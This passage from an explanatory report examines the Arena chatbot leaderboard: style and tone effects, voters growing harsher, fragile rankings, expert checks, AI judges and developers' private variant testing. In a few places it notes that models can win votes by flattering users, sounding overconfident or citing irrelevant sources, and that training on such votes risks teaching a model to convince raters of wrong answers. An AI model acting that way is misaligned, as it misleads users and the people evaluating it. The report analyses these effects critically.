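| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

ChatGPT-4o stayed first. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the adjustment for formatting than from the one for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on the length and formatting of its own answers as well as on how much voters reward each.

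### Tone, and what Arena does now

A positive tone can also win votes. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the fit, using a Gemini model to label each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Emoji made almost no difference. Adjusting for style and tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

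The raw win rates overstate the effect of tone, since cheerful answers may come from models that are better in other ways. In the regression, which accounts for the models' scores, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena suggests this is because some people ask chatbots to insult them for fun and vote for the one that does.

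Style control is now part of Arena's rating model. In August 2025, however, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit the default for its ranking of search tools, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. Scale AI also has a style control for its own ranking by user votes, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

### Structure can be part of a good answer

Style control may also remove real quality. Someone comparing three mortgages may vote for an answer with headings and a list because it is easier to understand, but the adjustment removes this advantage as if it were only decoration. LMSYS acknowledged the problem with the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. The regression attributes the whole gain to length.

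The length coefficient may also include reactions to refusals, which tend to be short and which people who wanted an answer tend to vote against. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a feature that the fit could include, but its first version had only the four features above.

The adjustment can also remove too little, because it leaves in any votes a model wins by flattering users or sounding more certain than it should. A style-controlled score therefore doesn't measure substance alone. It is most useful to people who won't see the formatting, such as programmers who feed the answers into another program. The ordinary score may be a better guide for people who will read the answers on a screen.

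To separate the explanations, someone would have to show voters the same content in randomly chosen lengths and layouts. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, studied the roles of style and substance using methods for estimating demand for products. In Caoui's model of the votes, improvements in the AI models' intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and for 71% on coding tasks. If that is right, Arena's voters reward substance, especially on technical work, but also place considerable value on other qualities.

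### Unchanged models, harsher verdicts

The "both are bad" button lets voters judge two answers against their own standard. Chen and colleagues asked whether that standard had changed. They needed models that had stayed the same, so they used 33 dated versions that companies offer as fixed and 73 open models whose files are public. They excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", because a company could switch to a newer model under the same name. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

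They then compared later verdicts on each pair with earlier ones. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Most pairs were compared for only a few months, so this trend comes from many short, overlapping periods, and 92% of the votes are from 2024. In a simpler comparison of the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

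Across the whole site the share hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved enough over that period that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Voters had also become harsher, which roughly offset the improvement in answers.

Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Ties didn't change either, so the additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes that picked a winner. The stronger model's share was stable only in 2024. In the first months of the data, when there were few votes, it fell by as much as 9 points and then recovered only about half of that.

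The gap between two models' scores can shrink even when voters' preference between them stays the same. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each model, like a tie. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 64% of votes are decisive, it leads by about 75 points. If harsher voters choose "both are bad" more often and the decisive share drops to 50%, its lead falls to about 58 points.

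### Did the voters change, or something else?

According to Chen and colleagues, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of the voter's standard. More rejections could therefore mean that voters raised their standards or examined answers more closely. They could also mean that the answers got worse, because people asked harder questions or companies ran the same models with different settings. A redesign of the voting page might also have had an effect. Chen and colleagues tested these possibilities by repeating the calculation on narrower comparisons.

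| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for each prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within the periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
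| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A new system prompt or output limit would often change how much a model writes, so the models with stable answer lengths serve as a check on hidden settings. To account for changes to the voting page, Chen and colleagues used the public history of its code, which records 56 of them. They gave each period between changes its own average, so a sudden jump after a redesign couldn't contribute to the trend. The jumps at the eleven largest changes were no bigger on average than those at arbitrary dates.

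The prompts are the weakest point, because the log doesn't contain their text. The measured features of the conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in verdicts on the same pair, which leaves much about the questions unknown. Votes on frequently repeated prompts gave a similar rise of 1.61 points, but there were too few to rule out no rise. Chen and colleagues also calculated how large a hidden change in the prompts would have to be to explain the rise. If a full description of the prompts could explain 10% of the variation, and the hidden features mattered as much as the measured ones, the rise would still be 0.98 points a month. It would reach zero only if the full description could explain 23%. Harder questions may account for some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

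The same voters became harsher, so a change in who voted can't be the whole explanation. Experience on the site can't fully explain it either, because people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Seeing an especially strong model in one battle didn't make a voter harsher in the next.

Chen and colleagues think that people got used to better AI and came to expect more of every model. This explanation fits the results, but the log doesn't show which other chatbots people had used. The quality of the models on the site also rose at an almost steady rate over these months, so anything else that grew steadily then would fit the results too. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether voters have kept getting harsher since.

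### What a moving standard does to training labels

Of 18 unchanged models with plenty of votes, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company tracking user approval could easily have mistaken this for a decline in the models. Chen and colleagues correct for changes in voters' harshness by using other unchanged models as a reference. For each of the 18, they estimated how harsh voters were each month from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted that estimate from the model's own record. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

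The same problem affects training data made up of ratings of single answers, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. An answer that people accepted in 2023 would be more likely to get a thumbs-down from similar people in 2024. If a developer pools labels from both years, a reward model could learn to favour whatever was typical of answers in 2023, only because voters were more lenient then. Pairwise votes are safer because the same voter judges both answers on the same day. Chen and colleagues didn't train a model on such labels, so the size of the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

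Removing the drift isn't always right, because if people now need more from a chatbot, the harsher labels are the better guide to what they want. Chen and colleagues suggest that platforms report approval by both a fixed standard and the current one. They also suggest asking which answer in each pair is better and whether each is good enough.

### How few votes hold up a ranking

A ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can depend on a handful of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every set would take too long, so they used a formula that estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They removed the votes that contributed most, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that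 the order had changed.

Removing just two votes (0.003%) from a public sample of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were closely matched preview versions of GPT-4. The second-placed one had lost a battle to Vicuna 13B and another to StripedHyena Nous 7B, both ranked far lower, and it moved into first place when those two losses were removed. In a Bradley–Terry fit, an unexpected defeat lowers a model's score more than an expected one. The two prompts were about how to package Python code and which C++ projects a student could put on a CV. When Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the answers, it rated the losing one clearly better both times.

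Sensitivity to a worst-case removal of votes is a different kind of uncertainty from the sampling error that Arena's confidence intervals cover. Removing votes at random takes them from both sides, so most of the effects cancel, whereas a worst-case removal takes only votes that push the result in the same direction.

Suppose A beats B by 51,000 votes to 49,000. The lead of 2,000 is more than six times what chance would typically produce, so it is statistically significant. Deleting 2,001 votes at random would still leave A ahead by about 1,960, but deleting 2,001 of A's votes would make B the winner, even though 98% of the votes remain. With a million votes split in the same proportions, the confidence interval would be narrower, but deleting about 2% of the votes, all from A, would still change the winner.

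Huang and colleagues made the same comparison on the Arena sample. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Rankings based on confidence intervals were more stable, but 29 removals were still enough to change which models shared first place. The method can miss some influential sets of votes, so the true minimum may be lower in some cases.

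The result mainly shows how little separated the top two models. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of the data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. The sample is less than 1% the size of the current text ranking's 9.2 million votes, so the result does not show that removing two votes would change today's leader. It also does not mean that anyone cast those two votes dishonestly. Deliberately false votes are a separate problem, which the leaderboard audits examine.

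Close contests outside AI are just as fragile. In a record of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 games changed which team ranked first. Changing the leader on MT-bench, a test that used 80 carefully designed questions and skilled judges, mostly graduate students, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The better questions and judges may not fully explain this difference, because MT-bench compared only six models. Huang and colleagues recommend that arenas filter out prompts that don't help distinguish models, send specialised questions to people who know the subject, and ask voters how confident they are.

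## Votes set against experts, fact checks and tests

To find out whether voters chose well, researchers have to judge the same answers, or the same models, by some other means.

### How often the crowd agreed with experts

In 2024 LMSYS asked two experts, both graduate students at UC Berkeley, to judge a random sample of 160 Arena battles. Each battle compared GPT-4 Turbo, then the top-ranked model, with either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer. LMSYS told them to check facts carefully with outside sources such as a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle.

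| Agreement between | Battles against Llama 2 13B | Battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts with no right answer. In most comparisons, the crowd agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other, which LMSYS attributed mainly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

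The one-sided matchups inflate the agreement rates. Against Llama 2 13B, the crowd chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and expert 1 chose it 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked it at those rates without reading anything would agree about 75% of the time, if neither ever called a tie. The crowd and expert 1 agreed slightly less often than that. By the same calculation, the two experts would agree 79% of the time by chance, and they agreed 89.8% of the time. But against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the crowd's agreement with the two experts exceeded chance by 7 and 12 percentage points, while the experts' agreement with each other exceeded it by only 4.

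Even so, the crowd and both experts put GPT-4 Turbo far ahead in both matchups. Mistakes in individual votes can cancel out if they don't favour one model. But GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than either opponent, so the check can't show whether a crowd and experts would agree on how to rank two models of similar strength.

Surge AI reported a much worse result in a blog post that calls LMArena a cancer on AI. Its staff reread 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them and strongly disagreed with 39%. If those votes were typical and Surge's verdicts were right, Arena's visitors would do no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the LMSYS check, or with the steady preference for stronger models that Chen and colleagues found in the vote log. Surge sells data labelled by experts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that crowds judge badly. Its figure is better evidence that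 many individual votes are doubtful than that the overall ranking is wrong.

### Confident wording and unread citations

Extra votes can't correct for errors that the style of an answer hides from most voters.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone can hide errors. They had language models answer the same prompts in a more or less assertive tone, and in simpler or more complex language. Some paid raters scored the answers' overall quality, and others marked specific kinds of error, such as false statements and contradictions. The second group marked fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers.

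On its own, that result could mean that the assertive answers were more accurate, since an instruction about tone can also change the content of a model's answers. Hosking and colleagues therefore carefully checked a sample of answers themselves and found that the raters had missed factual errors, and had missed more of them in assertive answers. Asking people to look for errors, instead of asking which answer they like, doesn't fully solve the problem, because a confident tone affects that judgement too. The raters were paid crowd workers, so the effect may differ in size among Arena's visitors, who choose their own questions and may know more about them.

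Citations can mislead voters in a similar way. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes from a version of Arena for chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims they were attached to. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones.

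Voters could have opened the links, but many apparently treated the mere presence of a citation as evidence. *Search Arena* analysed existing votes and did not add or remove citations at random, so answers with many citations may also have been better in ways the regression missed. That possibility would not explain why irrelevant citations did nearly as well. Style control could subtract the average benefit of extra citations, but it would do so for honest and misleading answers alike. A developer who trains on such votes also risks teaching a model to convince raters of wrong answers, a risk that later experiments tested directly.

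### Asking different people

LMSYS warned that relying mainly on hobbyists and researchers could bias its results, and noted that its study overlooked safety.

Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, built its HUMAINE ranking to find out what a more representative public prefers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes how 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK talked with pairs of models from a set of 28. The participants named an overall winner and also compared the models on narrower qualities. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups, then weighted the groups to match census figures.

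Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the true leader. The other models' positions could shift substantially with the age of the participants, who disagreed more by age than by any other demographic factor the study measured.

Even modest disagreement between groups can reorder a close ranking. Suppose younger people prefer model A to model B by 56% to 44%, and older people prefer B by the same margin. On a site where 80% of voters are young, A would win 53.6% of the votes and lead by 25 rating points. In a country where 40% of adults are in the younger group, B would lead by 8. That 33-point change is larger than the 26-point gap between first and tenth place on Arena in late November 2026. No voter in this example has made a mistake, so neither ranking is correct for everyone.

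PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 models. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values, then scored competing answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Some conversations were deliberately about values or controversial subjects. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on which participants they included. However, PRISM has too few participants from most countries to produce reliable national rankings.

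SciArena, which launched in 2025, collects votes from people with relevant expertise. Its first votes, about 13,000, came from 102 researchers who compared answers to questions about the scientific literature. They ranked OpenAI's o3 first, while HUMAINE's participants ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. The two groups also judged answers to different questions, so expertise may not explain the different rankings.

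### Arena against a test-based index

Rankings based on tests can differ much more from Arena's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered Arena's text ranking in seventh place in the week to 22 November 2026, three places below Meta's Muse Wonder, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts the two in the opposite order. Fable 5.2 has the top score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026), while Muse Wonder has 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

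Such comparisons can mislead if the two rankings use different settings. Many models let the user choose the reasoning effort, and in October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum. Both rankings used the "max" setting for Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder. The test conditions still don't match exactly, because Artificial Analysis gives models tools for some tests and labels its Fable entry "default fallback", a label that doesn't appear in Arena's listing.

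The table also includes other models for comparison. The index scores for Carbon and Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which gives scores at each model's top effort setting. Opus 5.5 ran at a different setting on Arena, and Carbon may have too.

| Model | Arena rank | Arena score (setting) | Intelligence Index (setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
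| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,527 (high) | 60 (top) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 (high) | 50 (high) |
| Muse Wonder | 4 | 1,511 (max) | 44 (max) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1,506 (high) | 59 (top) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1,503 (max) | 65 (max) |
| GLM 5.3 | 30 | 1,482 (max) | 32 (max) |

Muse Wonder scored 8 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Arena, but the margins of error were 6 points for Muse Wonder and 9 for Fable 5.2, so their intervals overlap and the votes don't show that Fable 5.2 is worse. Even if the gap were exact, Muse Wonder would win only 51% of their battles. The disagreement between the two sources is therefore about whether there is a large difference between the models.

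The Intelligence Index and Arena's text ranking measure different things. The index combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In one test, models change real software projects and are graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Another consists of research-level physics problems. Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes per task. On Arena's text ranking, visitors ask whatever they like and judge the replies by reading them.

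A large advantage on hard prompts can almost disappear when they are mixed with easier ones. Suppose a model wins 80% of the time on the hardest tenth of prompts and half the time on the rest. It wins 53% overall, which is a lead of about 21 Elo points. If voters can't recognise the better answer to the hard prompts, the lead shrinks further.

LMSYS saw a similar pattern in 2024 when it compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations.

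Scores at the top of the text ranking are close. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older model with more than 84,000 votes, had the same rounded score as the company's Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one commentator's opinion, but it fits both rankings.

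Arena's users also favoured Fable 5.2 on harder work. It led the site's front-end ranking, which covers building web pages and apps, with a score of 1,824. It also led the agent ranking, which uses signals such as the ratio of praise to complaints to measure how models do on multi-step tasks. OpenAI had no model in the text top ten but four in the front-end top ten, so the task people judge may affect the result more than whether the evaluation uses votes or tests.

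The index isn't a complete measure of quality either. Lee reported for the research organisation Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led another index built from tests. Yet the text top ten for the week to 15 November, which IT之家 also published, contained no OpenAI model. When GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes this and adds that the new model often struggles to work out what a user wants. A test with precisely specified tasks may not reveal this problem, even though a person notices it within a few minutes.

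### AI judges that imitate the crowd

Collecting votes is slow, so developers often use a language model as the judge and check whether its ranking resembles Arena's. Among the best-known results is a 98.6% correlation with human rankings for Arena-Hard, a test that Li and colleagues built in 2024 from difficult Arena prompts. The same year, Dubois and colleagues raised the correlation of another test, AlpacaEval, from 0.94 to 0.98 by correcting for the judge's preference for long answers.

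Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They ranked 22 models on the 750 prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard. Tests of this kind usually save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, called the anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of the 22 models as the anchor and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 and averaged 0.48.

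Part of the contrast between the average of 0.48 and AlpacaEval's 0.98 comes from the use of different statistics. The 0.48 is Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the judge and Arena agreed on about 74% of pairs on average. The 0.98 is a Spearman correlation, which compares the positions of models in the two lists and usually gives a higher number. For typical data, a Kendall's tau of 0.48 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67, which is still far below 0.98.

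The choice of anchor explains some of the remaining disagreement with Arena. The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to o3, the result doesn't show which of them is better. Mid-ranking anchors separate the other models more evenly. But the anchor-based rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with the judge's own ranking from all possible pairs. Most of the disagreement with Arena must therefore come from differences between the judge and the voters, or between the test's prompts and what Arena's visitors ask.

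The choice of models can also change the correlation a great deal, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a test includes ten strong models and ten weak ones. The judge always ranks a strong model above a weak one but orders the models within each group at random. Its expected correlation with the true ranking is 0.75 by Spearman's measure and 0.53 by Kendall's. If the test includes only the ten strong models, both expected correlations fall to zero because the easy comparisons between strong and weak models are gone.

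The 2024 tests covered models of widely different ability, from small open models to the best commercial ones, which made a high correlation easier to reach. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the same 22 models throughout, so their study doesn't measure how much the range of ability affected the correlation. For someone choosing between two leading models, a correlation calculated among leading models only would be more useful.

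Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that, to reliably detect a 55–45 difference between two models, a judge needs 617 prompts on which the models get different results against the anchor. Since many prompts give the same result for both models, the test would need 1,012 to 1,372 prompts in total, more than it contains.

Agreement on individual answers is also lower than the headline correlations. In the LMSYS check, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd 75.6% of the time in both matchups and with the experts between 76.3% and 81.0% of the time. On SciArena, the best AI judge at launch correctly predicted the researchers' preferences 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

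A judge that reproduced Arena's ranking perfectly would not be an independent measure of quality. If voters reward unsupported citations, the judge must reward them too.

### What voters can and can't check

Apart from matters of taste, votes follow quality most closely when voters can test the result. Someone who asks for a web page can open it and try the buttons, which may be why Arena's front-end ranking separates models that look equal in the text ranking. Experts can also judge answers in their own field that would mislead other people, though they may still need time and a search engine.

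Even a working page shows only part of a model's coding skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test in the October index, but ranked seventeenth for front-end work in the week to 22 November. Clicking through a page also won't reveal security holes or code that another programmer will find hard to change.

Voters have the most trouble judging answers about unfamiliar facts. Meta's small model Muse Ember declines to answer 64% of the questions in a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, which helps keep its rate of invented answers to half that of Claude Haiku 5.5. The test gives credit for this because it has an answer key. Voters without an answer key have little reason to choose a model that declines to answer over one that answers confidently.

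Safety is difficult to judge from an ordinary conversation because problems may not arise during it. HUMAINE's participants called a tie 65% of the time when they compared models on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when they judged them overall.

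## How model makers and outsiders have moved leaderboard positions

A model's position on Arena depends on how people vote and on which version its developer enters. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its high Arena score. The score came from an experimental version, which had reached second place. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

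Meta told The Verge that it had optimised the experimental version for chat. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences. It added that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected. LMArena also released more than 2,000 battles for public review and promised to change its rules.

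This required no false votes. Voters preferred the experimental version, probably in part for its style and tone, since it ranked lower when LMArena adjusted for them. But anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank got a different model from the one people had voted for.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported an audit of Arena based on 2 million battles and covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of its authors worked for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models in the ranking, and they say this experience prompted the study.

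Arena's public data leave out private variants, the unreleased versions that developers test on the site under an alias. Singh and colleagues therefore collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and identified the makers of the unnamed models from the models' self-descriptions. They found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 in the separate ranking for models that can read images.

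These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems, for example, identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers couldn't identify the makers of 14 other models. The audit period also ended just before the release of Llama 4, when Meta had more reason than usual to test. Even so, the audit found evidence of large-scale private testing that the public ranking didn't show.

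Singh and colleagues' main complaint is that a company could test many variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished. They also say that only a few favoured companies knew they could do this. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy published in March 2024. It said that large labs submit more models because they develop more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

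That weakens the charge of favouritism, at least in Cohere's case. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test multiple variants, so it had evidently not made this clear in its existing policy.

In its first public answer, LMArena said it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that this doesn't address the problem, since the company can use the scores to decide which model to release. Willison wanted the top-ranked model to carry a note on how many variants its developer had tested and how the others had scored.

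### Luck and fit in the best of many tests

Suppose a developer tests 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,400. Each copy gets about 1,200 votes, which gives its score a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 1,420. A rival that enters an equally good model once will score 1,400 on average. In the Arena ranking of 22 November 2026, 20 points was enough to separate first place from fourth.

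Fresh votes remove this advantage because the luck doesn't carry over to them. If Arena discards the test votes, the chosen copy's expected score returns to 1,400 immediately. If it pools old and new votes, the expected error falls to 10 points once there are as many new votes as old ones, and to 2 points with nine times as many.

Now suppose the 27 variants really differ. One is warmer, another writes longer answers and a third is better at code, so their true scores are centered on 1,400 with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring variant will average about 1,445. About 9 of the extra 45 points are luck and will disappear as more people vote. The other 36 will remain, because Arena's voters prefer that variant.

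Much of the dispute over the size of the effect arises because the two sides describe different cases. LMArena calculates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with the same number of votes. Their formula slightly overstates the gain, which is about 14 points when calculated exactly from the same standard error. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix puts the gain at about 56 points, most of which would remain as new votes came in.

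The audit's simulated gains are less useful as evidence. The May 2025 text reports a gain of about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 variants in another, and only the second figure matches the appendix. Neither figure appears in Singh and colleagues' slides for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the final version. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, which matters because doubling the spread roughly doubles the gain.

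LMArena also argues that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is right if voters' preferences track quality. But a variant that wins because it is more cheerful or writes longer answers would keep its gain just as a better model would, and collecting more votes can't show whether the gain came from quality or style.

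Singh and colleagues measured only the benefit of choosing the best variant. They didn't test whether entering many near-copies also changes the order of other models, as it can in voting theory.

### A live test with Cohere's models

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues tried multiple submissions on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can read images, without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. They also entered two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests.

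| Models entered | Lower score (approximate interval) | Higher score (approximate interval) | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1,052 (1,030–1,073) | 1,069 (1,046–1,088) | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1,059 (1,036–1,077) | 1,097 (1,072–1,126) | 9 |

LMArena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. (It gives the lower score as 1,054 instead of 1,052.) With intervals this wide, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore unsurprising, but it confirms that chance alone can put four other models between two copies of the same one. A developer who entered two copies and kept the better score would gain about 6 points on average.

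Voters probably did prefer one of the two different variants, even though the variants' intervals also overlap. If voters liked both equally, a gap of 38 points or more would occur only about 3% of the time. Cohere's internal tests had not singled out the preferred variant as better. This comparison covered only one pair of variants, so it can't show how much a company gains from testing 27.

### Who gets the battles, and the prompts

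Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. At their peaks, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the most frequently shown model from Reka, a small startup.

These figures are for each company's most frequently shown model on the day it was shown most, in samples of 100 to about 200 battles, so chance and launch dates inflate them. OpenAI's peak was 34 of 100 battles, the day after it released GPT-4.5. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

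Extra battles benefit a developer mainly by giving it more data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, while the maker of a model hosted by someone else could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving that model. Private variants also bring in more prompts. The share that Cohere collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose files are public but whose licences may restrict their use, together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

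LMArena disputed the audit's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said that open models made up 40.9%. LMArena's figure includes open-weight models, which the audit counts separately. Adding the audit's two groups together gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

### Training on Arena's data

Old prompts are useful for training because visitors often ask the same things. Between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of the single-question prompts that Cohere received from Arena were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that models could overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site, doing well there without improving elsewhere.

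To test this, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training runs were the same length and differed only in how much of the data came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

The researchers compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

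| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112% according to Singh and colleagues. LMArena replied that the experiment is weak evidence about the live site, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its results correlate highly with Arena's rankings. But a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data will gain as much with human voters as with the judge.

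The experiment also can't show whether overfitting caused the gain. Arena's data may have taught the model to answer open-ended requests better, and a multiple-choice test might not detect that. A separate set of open-ended prompts from people who don't use Arena would have been a better check. The result does show that Arena data can greatly help a developer do well on Arena's kind of prompt. Singh and colleagues think the largest companies may have had 5 to 10 times as much of this data as the experiment used.

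### Models that leave without notice

Arena can't keep every old model in its battles, but Singh and colleagues found that it had stopped showing many of them without saying so. Of the 243 public models, 205 averaged 10 or fewer battles between early March and late April 2025, but Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Inactive or retired models made up 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models.

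A retired model's old results still affect the ranking even after visitors start asking for different things. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D was retired before most battles moved to the second task, B kept its early wins over D and avoided the later losses. The final ranking put B and C too high, and A and D too low.

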